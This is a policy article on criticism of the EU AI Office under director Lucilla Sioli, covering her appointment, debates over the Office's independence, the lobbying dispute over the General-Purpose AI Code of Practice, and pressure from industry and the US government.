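# Criticism of the EU AI Office under Lucilla Sioli and the Commission's replies

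## The AI Office, its director and the dispute over its leadership

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises the makers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These models can do many different tasks, and companies build them into many products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Office is a directorate within the Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), rather than a separate agency. Lucilla Sioli, an economist who has worked for the Commission since 1997, has been its director since June 2024. The Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which applies in stages.

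Civil-society groups and some members of the European Parliament (MEPs) say that the Office let companies weaken the rules on GPAI models and that it is too small to enforce what remains. Companies and the US government, by contrast, say the rules are too heavy. Most of these critics criticize the Office or the whole Commission rather than Sioli personally, and the replies come sometimes from her and sometimes from a commissioner or a spokesperson. The earliest dispute was over who should hold her job and whether a directorate of the Commission was the right place for such a regulator.

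### What providers must do, and what the Office can do to them

The AI Act divides GPAI models into two tiers. Every provider, meaning the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data and respect EU copyright law. Providers of the most capable models, which count as carrying systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm), have further duties. As Novelli, Hacker and colleagues set out in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (2024), these providers must evaluate their models, including by red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses), assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The law presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can also place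 a model below that threshold in the upper tier, and the provider can contest that decision.

A provider can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document from July 2025 drafted by independent experts. In *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025), a public conversation at CSIS, a Washington think tank, Sioli described the Code as a kind of checklist for her staff. She said that a company that does not sign has to prove compliance some other way, and that the Office will ask it more questions.

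The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but only to models that came onto the market after that date. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the Office could only engage informally with companies. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, the 2026 law that postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, did not change that date.

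*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how these powers escalate. The Office can first demand technical documentation, training-data summaries and other compliance papers under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel (a body of independent experts created by the AI Act) raises an alert about systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It may bring in outside experts and require access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can then order the provider to comply, to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before evaluating or ordering anything, the Office may open what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make promises from that dialogue legally binding and close the matter.

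Article 101 backs each of these steps with fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Some articles, such as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, cite fines of up to 7 percent. That ceiling applies to the short list of AI uses that the Act prohibits outright, not to breaches of the GPAI duties.

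Saying that the Office can impose fines is also shorthand. The Office has no legal personality, as Novelli and colleagues point out. It prepares binding decisions, which the Commission then takes. Much of the argument about its independence depends on this division of roles.

### The months without a head

The Commission decided to create the Office on 24 January 2024 and formally opened it on 21 February, without a director. In March a spokesperson said the search would start only once the AI Act had passed its last formal vote. Kroet reported in *Commission to look for head of AI Office* (2024) that, until then, two existing DG CONNECT policy units were doing the Office's work under their existing managers. Both units were in the directorate that Sioli already ran. She was mentioned as a possible candidate for the post, as was Dragoș Tudorache, the Romanian liberal MEP who had steered the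 AI Act through Parliament with Brando Benifei and was not standing for re-election.

Some of Tudorache's colleagues wanted a say in the choice. On 11 April, Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens, Svenja Hahn of the liberal Renew group and Axel Voss of the centre-right EPP put a priority question to the Commission, *Selection procedure for and profile of the director* (2024). They wanted an international expert with a proven record who understood both the technology and its governance, could hold firm against "unprecedented lobbying efforts" and could keep talented staff from leaving. They also asked how the selection would work and whether candidates would appear at public hearings in the Parliament. The Commission's spokesperson had said the month before that the ordinary internal rules for management posts would apply.

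Impatience over the vacancy had spread by May. *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development*, by the digital policy service Digital Watch, described the Office as "understaffed and leaderless" with 64 deliverables ahead of it, but acknowledged that such a pace is common in public institutions. Sioli told a business conference on 15 May that an official communication would come within a couple of weeks. Other officials were less hopeful, as Kroet's *Clarity on head of AI Office likely after summer* (2024) reported on 23 May. Six days later the Commission named Sioli as head, with effect from 16 June.

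The gap lasted about four months from the founding decision and closed more than a year before any GPAI duty applied. In hindsight, the complaint about delay looks weaker than the complaint about secrecy. CAIDP Europe, a civil-society group that works on AI policy, called the creation of the Office timely in *EU AI Office* (2024) but regretted the opacity around it.

Tudorache was mentioned again in mid-June, when Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) relayed a report by the French outlet Contexte that he would lead the new AI safety unit, which deals with GPAI models with systemic risk. Four days later, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported that the post was still vacant.

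### An insider in charge

Sioli holds two doctorates in economics, from the University of Southampton and the Catholic University of Milan. Before June 2024 she was Director for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Industry in DG CONNECT. According to ISES Global's biography *Lucilla Sioli*, the job covered AI and semiconductor policy, including the AI Act and the Chips Act, and research funding for microelectronics, photonics and robotics. The Commission built the AI Office largely from her directorate. CAIDP Europe compared the organisation charts before and after and judged the Office a "slight adaptation" of the existing directorate. Kilian Gross, who had been developing AI policy at DG CONNECT, took over the regulation unit. The speaker page *Lucilla Sioli* from AI Week, an Italian AI conference, still listed her as director in spring 2026, and there has been no sign of a successor since.

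Sioli fits one half of the three MEPs' profile much better than the other. Few people can know the AI Act better than she does, since her directorate developed the policy behind it. But she is not an AI scientist, and her career has been in policy and research funding. The MEPs wrote their question seven weeks before her appointment and named nobody, so it would be unfair to read it as a verdict on her.

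The Commission responded to doubts about technical authority partly through the Office's design. Under the plan of May 2024, the head of the Office was to work under the guidance of a scientific adviser, according to *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence*, by Agence Europe. Thierry Breton, then commissioner for the internal market, promised that the new Office would give the Commission "the necessary expertise", as Eunews (2024) quoted him. The sharpest criticism of inside hiring was about the adviser's post. Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* when the Office was a little over 100 days into its set-up and that post was still empty. They thought it highly unlikely that the EU institutions already employed a scientist of the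 required standing, and noted that Britain and the United States had hired former DeepMind and OpenAI researchers for their own AI safety institutes, but they made no such argument about the directorship. A lawyer or an economist can run a regulator well with strong scientists close by, so the strength of the doubts about technical authority depends on whether the Commission found such scientists.

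The choice of director has little effect on the AI Office's independence. Novelli and colleagues observe that DG CONNECT's management plan sets the Office's priorities and its share of the resources, and that neither the AI Act nor the Office's founding decision specifies how much autonomy it has. A prominent outsider appointed instead of Sioli would have worked under the same plan. They lean towards a separate agency that would have its own legal identity, like the European Medicines Agency, and could take binding decisions at some distance from the Commission's political agenda. They also warn that such an agency might become isolated from the rest of the EU machinery, or drift away from the Commission's policy with too little democratic control.

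Kai Zenner and Maria Koomen took the argument further in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (2026). Zenner runs the office of Voss, one of the three MEPs who had asked about the director; Koomen is an independent analyst. They object that the Commission writes, enforces and evaluates digital laws while also negotiating trade and security with the governments whose companies it polices. They propose turning the EU's existing executive agency for health and digital programmes into a Digital Enforcement Agency during the 2028–2034 budget period and giving it the supervision of GPAI providers. The agency would become fully independent later, through treaty change. They propose going step by step partly because, under a 1958 Court of Justice ruling, EU agencies may not exercise wide policy-making discretion.

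Their evidence of political interference, however, comes from other laws. They cite decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act that the Commission delayed after US tariff threats, and a Google fine that it held back. They had no GPAI case to cite, because the Office's powers were one month old when they published. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, is more cautious on this point. Bruegel agrees that the risk of political bias has grown, and thinks the Commission could either give in to pressure from Washington and spare US companies or punish them to please European industry. It found no evidence of wrong enforcement so far, but concedes that a decision not to open a case leaves little trace. It recommends an independent agency for the EU's platform law, the Digital Services Act, but concludes that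 separation "may be currently unsuitable" for the AI Act, where it is unlikely for now to be both more effective and legally and technically feasible. Analysts who see a growing risk of political bias therefore disagree about taking GPAI enforcement away from the Commission.

The public hears the Commission's case for keeping the AI Office in-house mainly from its critics. Zenner and Koomen report that insiders stress the synergies of handling implementation and enforcement together, but reply that the AI Office and the teams for the two platform laws have struggled to coordinate even on a shared problem such as deepfakes. Sioli has presented coordination as one of the Office's strengths. *Enforcing the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the summary of a talk she gave in February 2025 at the IIEA, an Irish institute for European affairs, emphasizes the Office's role in getting regulators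 in different sectors and countries to cooperate coherently. If colleagues in the same department find that hard, the argument for keeping them together is weaker, though a separate agency would also have to coordinate with those teams.

### Promoting AI and policing it

Petropoulos and Reddel's second objection concerned the director's whole job. They doubted that a single body should be in charge of innovation, safety and regulation, since these aims often conflict. They suggested that if the Commission could not recruit outside scientists, the Office might have to keep to regulation and leave the promotion of European AI to a new research institution, a "CERN for AI" like the one Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had proposed.

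The European Commission's (2024) decision creating the Office described a "twin objective" of promoting the uptake of AI and addressing its risks. *The European AI Office*, on the EU portal data.europa.eu, lists six units. Judging by their names, two supervise (compliance and AI safety) and four promote AI (robotics and research excellence, uses that benefit society, innovation policy, and health and the life sciences).

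Sioli acknowledges this openly. At CSIS in August 2025 she said that at least three or four of the six units work on policy and on funding research and innovation. Asked about her path to the job, she first described the Office's purpose as giving Europe the means to develop AI, and then turned to the AI Act. A year earlier, the abstract of her talk *View of AI from the European Commission* (2024) for the machine-learning conference ICML had begun with safety and the Act. She sees no conflict between the two, because in her view people and businesses will only use AI that they trust, and rules create trust. She calls innovation policy and trust policy "two sides of the same coin". She attributed Europe's lag behind the United States to fragmented markets, not regulation, and estimated that the Act leaves about 90 percent of the AI market unregulated.

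This is a coherent reply to companies that call the rules a brake on innovation, though the 90 percent is her own estimate. It is a weaker answer to Petropoulos and Reddel's worry. Rules may help the uptake of AI in general and still hinder a particular product, and then somebody in the Office has to decide which aim comes first. Novelli and colleagues imagine such a case, in which a healthcare system handles sensitive patient data and the AI Office might stress its medical benefits while the European Data Protection Board insists on strict data protection. With GPAI models, the awkward case would be a European provider whose growth the Office's other units exist to encourage. Zenner and Koomen add that the Commission has reasons to spare national champions when it needs their governments' votes. None of this shows that Sioli has favoured anyone. A director can only manage the conflict, because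 it is built into the mandate the Commission gave her.

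## How the Code was drafted and the charge that lobbying weakened it

The Code was the AI Office's first large task. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write it as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake. The Office admitted participants, called meetings and collected comments. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the Code as a help for companies while external bodies develop the technical standards. Its wording was worth contesting because Sioli's staff are to use it as a kind of checklist, and they may be less likely to press a provider about a risk it leaves out.

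### Three drafts and a missed deadline

The chairs released a first draft in November 2024 and a second in December. The third was due in the week of 17 February 2025 but came out on 11 March, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs described it as more streamlined, with refined commitments, and said they would finalise it based on feedback. Participants sent their last comments at the end of March, and the chairs then finished the text in private.

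The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May for the Code. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes an email in which the Office told participants to expect it "ahead of August 2025" instead. The Code appeared on 10 July, about ten weeks late and three weeks before the providers' duties began. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that the Commission had still not given companies its guidance on who counts as a GPAI provider. On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accepted the Code as adequate.

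The final text has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every GPAI provider, according to a summary on the legal site LexBlog. The longest argument was about the safety and security chapter, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

### Who could talk to the chairs

On 30 April 2025, before the Code was finished, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, the most detailed criticism of the drafting process. Their joint investigation draws on interviews with participants, some of them anonymous, and on lobby papers that Google and Microsoft submitted to EU member states. The groups claim that large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" from early on and used them to get a much weaker Code.

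The Commission often cites the breadth of participation. In *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Malta's data-protection regulator, the IDPC, repeated the Commission's figure of over 1,000 stakeholders. The campaigners say that more than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest and that the Office approved nearly 400 organisations. The figures may be compatible, since an organisation could send several people, but the number of participants reveals little about who had influence.

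Model providers had separate workshops with the working-group chairs. Fifteen of the invited companies, nearly half the total, were from the United States, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. European developers such as Mistral also took part. The other 350 or so organisations had no access to them, and sources told the investigators that the Office never sent those organisations the minutes, although it had committed to doing so.

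The other participants had working-group meetings and crowded plenaries. They submitted questions in advance on the polling platform Slido and voted on them, and the Office normally took the top ten. Some sources said it occasionally avoided the controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, only react with emojis, according to Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends free expression. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants, did not get one, and copied names off the screen to find possible allies. Civil society eventually got one dedicated workshop, after the third draft, where van der Geest says the organisers announced that only minor changes were still possible.

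The Commission replied publicly through its spokesperson Thomas Regnier rather than Sioli. He told Kroet that "No one received any 'structural favouring'" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The second statement is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend. Article 56 of the AI Act offered a better defence. It lets the Office invite all GPAI providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academia and others "may support the process". Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain similarly told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Office had included civil society without being obliged to and had given providers direct access.

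Google also complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. That was true by head count, but it matters much less if some thirty companies could discuss the text with the chairs separately.

An article in Tech Policy Press made the more serious accusation that, in the closing stage, the leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Showing a near-final text only to a few of the companies it will govern is much harder to defend than holding separate workshops, which can be justified as a way to find out what is technically feasible.

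### The complaint about the consultants

To support the drafting, the Office had also hired a consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS. All three had ties to model providers. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the Code. Accenture, which sells generative AI services and partners with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members included all the big technology companies.

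On 4 June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. According to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025), they named Wavestone and Intellera and argued that the Commission should reject any contractor with a vested commercial interest. The tender had ruled out conflicting interests that might harm the work. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the groups said the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions.

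Their own investigation contains the best reasons for caution. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest and that the arrangement was "not illegal", though it might be a political problem. Insiders said the consultants handled communications, managed participants and prepared meetings. They also said the consortium reviewed or summarised written comments that fed into the drafting. That work is more sensitive because a summary can give one objection more weight than another, though nobody has produced a summary that did so.

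There is still no sign of a published decision, so the allegation about the consultants remains, as in June 2025, neither upheld nor dismissed in public. The case is not among the key inquiries in the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025*. Anjinho also did not mention it when she described her three ongoing inquiries on AI in The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. One of those three, on technical standards for AI, began with a different complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory.

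### Fundamental rights in the second draft, the third draft and the final Code

The clearest example in the charge that lobbying weakened the Code's content is discrimination. The second draft required providers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks or a loss of human oversight, but let them choose whether to look at "additional risks for consideration". Large-scale illegal discrimination was among the systemic risks, while most other risks to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment were already optional.

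Google and Microsoft asked for discrimination to become an optional risk too, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that they used identical wording. The chairs made that change in the third draft. Four compulsory risks remained: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. A provider now had to deal with discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of its model.

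Objections arrived within days. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, notes that the compulsory list left out discrimination and harm to privacy, although the AI Act gives both as examples of systemic risk. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of organisations objected that child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent were also listed only in the voluntary appendix. Their letter, addressed to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, acknowledged the chairs' efforts.

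The most awkward letter for the Commission came on 25 March 2025, when eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen. Brando Benifei had steered the Act through Parliament, and Carme Artigas had led the talks for the Spanish presidency of the Council, which represents the national governments. The other six had negotiated for their political groups: the sitting MEPs Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn, Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky, and the former MEPs Deirdre Clune and Petar Vitanov. A year earlier, Voss, Hahn and van Sparrentak had also asked the Commission about the choice of director.

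They called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a Code to narrow what the legislators had agreed, Fortune (2025) reported. The Act's definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights alongside public health, safety and public security, so in their view a provider must assess all of them. They accused the drafters of confusing two steps. High capabilities or wide reach determine which models fall into the upper tier, they argued, but the provider of such a model must then examine every kind of systemic risk it poses, without further filters. They also cited EU case law under which only the legislature may settle the essential rules of a subject. They wanted Virkkunen to reject the final Code if it did not respect all this. Van Sparrentak wrote on social media that "Fundamental rights and democracy are not voluntary", according to Dutch News' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk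 regulations* (2025).

The negotiators were right that Article 3(65) of the Act names fundamental rights, but their objection to the filters was weaker. The chairs took both conditions from the law that the signatories had written. The same article defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models and includes the words "reasonably foreseeable". A drafter could honestly reason that small, cheap models discriminate too, so discrimination is not specific to the most capable ones. The letter also made the change look more sudden than it was. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’*, relayed the complaint that the third draft had introduced a hierarchy of risks, but the second draft already had one.

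A Commission spokesperson told Fortune that the Commission would reply to the letter in due course and that it "reserves its position at this stage pending the final draft". Benifei and other negotiators met the AI Office's experts the same day, and he was fairly hopeful afterwards. "I think the issues we raised have been considered," he said.

He had some reason to be. The final Code lists five types of risk that a provider must consider when it looks for systemic risks in its model, including risks to fundamental rights. Non-discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material appear among the examples. Previously, the list was only for "potential consideration". But discrimination did not return to the short list of risks that every provider in the upper tier must assess in full, which still has the same four entries as in March. The provider judges whether any other risk is systemic,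 using criteria that still include the link to high-impact capabilities. Van der Geest had said of the third draft, "It will be left up to the model providers to decide," and this remains largely true.

On this point, the final Code is stronger than the third draft and weaker than the second. The underlying legal duty did not change. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Code is meant as guidance on existing obligations and does not add to or extend them. By the same logic, it cannot remove any of them, so the AI Office could still ask a signatory why it had dismissed a risk of mass discrimination, though it is unclear whether it would.

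### What the lobby papers can prove

Google and Microsoft asked for a specific change, and the next draft contained it. The identical wording shows that they coordinated or worked from a common text. It does not show that the chairs made the change because the companies asked, and no chair says so in the published interviews. The legal definition gave the chairs a separate reason to make the change. The political climate may have given them another, since Virkkunen had promised in February that the Code would not create "any extra burden".

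The campaigners' own sources suggest that companies could influence the Code without private workshops. A voluntary code achieves little if the main companies stay out, and Meta had said it would not sign without significant changes. A civil-society representative told the investigators that the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". If that is correct, fairer meetings would have changed less than the two groups suppose, because the providers' leverage came from their ability to withhold their signatures. Regnier's denial, even if entirely accurate, would then address only the complaint about access, since the Code could have become weaker through channels open to everyone.

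Pressure from the other side also seems to have worked. After the March letters, the chairs put fundamental rights back into the compulsory part of the process. The order of events doesn't prove influence in either case, but if the third draft counts as evidence of industry's power over the text, the final version should count as evidence of Parliament's.

### Outside evaluation and copyright

Companies had less success in opposing outside evaluation, in which experts who do not work for a model's provider test the model. They resisted the requirement during the drafting, but it was still in the third draft, and the law firm Slaughter and May reported that industry bodies continued to object to "burdensome" external risk assessments. The final Code still requires providers of models with systemic risk to have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff.

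The Code kept the principle of outside evaluation, but its strength now depends on enforcement. A provider can skip the outside evaluators if it shows that its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The second exemption is sensible because there are few such evaluators, but it is easy to abuse unless the AI Office checks how hard the company looked.

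A participant from an AI governance non-profit said that copyright drew the fiercest lobbying. The early drafts would have had providers carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that this would reverse the burden of proof. In the third draft, the chairs reduced it to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" and replaced a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model with reasonable efforts to lower the risk of infringing output. CEATL, EFJ and EWC (2025), three federations representing over 550,000 writers, translators and journalists, wrote to Virkkunen to oppose a text whose vocabulary, they said, "rarely calls for commitment".

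They got part of what they wanted. The final chapter has five measures. One, quoted by EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, requires providers to "identify and comply with rights reservations" when they crawl the web. The wording on output became firmer again, and signatories commit to technical safeguards that prevent a model from unlawfully reproducing protected training content. But the chapter drops even the diluted check on datasets compiled by others, so it does little for an author whose books reached a model through such a dataset.

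Benifei voiced "serious concerns" about the transparency of training data in the second draft, according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*. He reportedly took a mixed view of the final text, crediting it with gains on rights and copyright but saying that providers had won important concessions. The comparison of the drafts supports both points.

### Who answers for the text

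Lagodinsky, another of the eight signatories, was not satisfied and asked the Commission to bring the Code into line with the AI Act. The Act requires providers to document how much energy a model consumes, but the Code seems to exempt them in certain circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend parts of it. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Lagodinsky complained to the Ombudsman in October 2025.

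The Commission's reply to Lagodinsky has implications beyond energy. The Commission appointed the experts, its AI Office ran the meetings, and it stresses that independent experts wrote the Code. If it cannot correct a single clause, then once the experts have finished, a critic who finds a conflict with the law has nobody to ask for a correction. The Commission did have influence during the drafting, as Benifei's meeting with the Office suggests, and it could have refused to approve the text. But the Code had missed its deadline, and refusing it in July 2025 would have left providers without one three weeks before their duties began, which made the threat of refusal less credible.

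Anjinho opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain why it believed it could not assess individual elements, and how it would decide whether to give the Code general validity across the EU through an implementing act (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). She closed the case on 8 October 2026. She encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's aims on energy consumption data, a milder outcome than the correction Lagodinsky had asked for (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

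## Pressure from companies and the US government against the rules

Technology companies followed the same drafts as the campaigners and complained that the Code was too demanding. Their objections covered both the Code's content and the timetable of the whole AI Act, and from April 2025 the US government supported them.

### The industry's case against the Code

*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, makes the case most fully. The Code was supposed to explain how to comply with the AI Act, but the paper says the drafters used the second draft to bring back ideas that the legislators had "debated and rejected". The eight negotiators who wrote to Virkkunen in March 2025 also accused the drafters of departing from the agreed law, but they objected that the drafters had removed duties.

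The paper's other objections are practical. The draft called for exact parameter counts (the number of adjustable values in a model), details of the training hardware and its energy use, and specifics about how a company licensed and processed its data. The paper warned that this would expose trade secrets and create security risks, and suggested size bands instead of exact figures. It also argued that compulsory outside assessments would put intellectual property at risk and create bottlenecks, and that reports every six months would keep essential staff from their work.

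CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, objected to the third draft on similar grounds. Its policy manager, Boniface de Champris, complained of copyright and transparency duties that "would threaten trade secrets" and said that companies still lacked legal certainty (Kroet, 2025, *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*). DOT Europe, another lobby group, pointed out that the AI Act does not require third-party risk assessments.

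De Champris also criticised the final Code. In CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a statement issued the day the Code was published, he granted that the safety measures had become clearer but called them "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", citing external evaluations as an example. He said the copyright chapter had got worse because it now included complaint handling, special requirements for search engines and a vague process for developing new opt-outs. He also argued that signatories would be worse off than companies that did not sign.

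The companies are right about what the AI Act says on outside testing. The Act mentions independent external testing only in a recital, as one option. A voluntary code can still ask for more than the legal minimum if companies are free to comply in another way. The industry could answer that this freedom is partly theoretical, since Sioli has said that her staff will put more questions to companies that do not sign. But those questions would burden non-signatories too, which would make de Champris's claim that signatories are worse off doubtful.

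The objection about trade secrets is weaker, because most of the documentation goes to the AI Office on request or to companies that build on the model, not to the public, and the Act requires the Commission to keep it confidential. The Act itself also requires the public summary of training data, so a softer Code would not have removed that duty. CCIA Europe had a better point about legal certainty, since the Commission published its guidelines on who counts as a GPAI provider on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began.

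### Who signed and who refused

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" in February 2025, while the experts were still drafting it. On 18 July he confirmed that Meta would not sign the final text. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he said (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He argued that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. His statement did not specify which measures, which makes it harder to assess than CCIA Europe's.

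Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it "supports AI safety" but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. The chapter xAI accepted includes the outside evaluations that CCIA Europe had singled out as disproportionate, while xAI objected most to the copyright provisions. An unnamed AI Office official had already told Kroet (2025), in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, that companies committing to only part of the Code must "fulfil their obligation in a different way" for the rest.

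The other large Western developers signed in full, some with reservations. Google announced its signature on 30 July but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Before Microsoft signed, its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company welcomed "the direct engagement by the AI Office with industry", in remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list did not include Meta, Apple or any Chinese developer.

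Most of Meta's direct competitors have signed the Code, which makes it hard to call unworkable. But their signatures don't prove that the burden is small, because a company may also sign to avoid additional questions.

### From a two-year pause to a call for investment

On 3 July 2025, a week before the final Code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a "two-year clock-stop" on the AI Act. According to Euronews' *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025), the companies, which included ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, wanted to postpone both the high-risk rules due in August 2026 and the GPAI duties due within a month. Of those four, only Mistral is a GPAI provider, and it later signed the Code.

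The executives complained of "unclear, overlapping" regulations. In a passage quoted by Silicon Canals, they wrote that a delay and a promise to put the quality of regulation before speed would show that Europe was "serious about its simplification and competitiveness agenda". Kaplan then cited their letter to support Meta's refusal, although the letter asked for more time and Meta was rejecting the Code itself.

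The Commission declined to grant a general grace period, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. But Virkkunen had said she would decide by the end of August whether to pause implementation if standards and guidelines were not ready in time, RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* reported. The GPAI duties began on 2 August as planned. Sioli defended the rules in Washington that month and blamed Europe's lag on fragmented markets rather than regulation.

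In an open letter of 15 October 2026, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), European founders and scientists asked the EU's heads of government and the presidents of the European Council and the Commission for "binding simplification" of all the EU's digital rules. The 59 signatories called the first Digital Omnibus, the package that included the AI Omnibus, "a welcome start". But their chapter on simplification does not mention the Code or the GPAI duties, or ask for a pause. It asks for a single legal regime under which a company can operate in every member state, and for common treatment of employee stock options. Other chapters ask for pension money for growing companies, new research institutions and a dedicated allocation for AI in the EU budget for 2028–2034.

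These requests fit fairly well with Sioli's view that fragmented markets are a problem. The founders want lighter regulation, but the AI Office does not have the power to grant most of what they ask for.

### The letter from Washington and the trade dispute

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments about the Code. The letter is not public, but people familiar with it told Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli (*Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*) that it opposed adopting the Code in its current form, called the Code excessively burdensome and also raised concerns about the AI Act. The US government also offered its technology experts to explain further. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reports that the letter insisted on withdrawal, while PYMNTS's *Trump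 Administration Steps Up Pressure On EU Digital Laws* (2025) describes a demand for changes.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the letter had arrived, and the Commission continued with the Code. The AI Office official who spoke to Kroet in May said that American companies remained "very proactive" and that their attitude had not changed when the administration did. The official attributed the missed May deadline to requests for a longer consultation.

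The letter repeated complaints that companies had already made in public. Kaplan had said in February that the new administration was prepared to defend American technology companies, and that Meta would make sure the administration understood "what we experience". His remarks show that Meta meant to press its complaints through the US government, but they do not prove that it asked for the letter.

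President Trump made the EU's technology rules a trade issue. At Davos in January 2025 he called them "a form of taxation". When the Commission fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million in April, a spokesperson for the US National Security Council called it "economic extortion". In August 2025 Trump threatened on Truth Social to impose new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. The fines were for breaches of competition rules and the threat covered digital regulation in general, so neither was aimed at the AI Office in particular. Tariff threats still matter to it because the Commission takes the Office's binding decisions and also negotiates trade with Washington.

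By 2026 the disagreement extended to the risks themselves. According to a POLITICO report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI, the idea that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, as a "hoax". He made no demand of the EU in that remark, but the Code's safety chapter requires providers to assess the possible loss of control over a model. A government that thinks the most extreme version of this danger is invented has little reason to support common rules against it.

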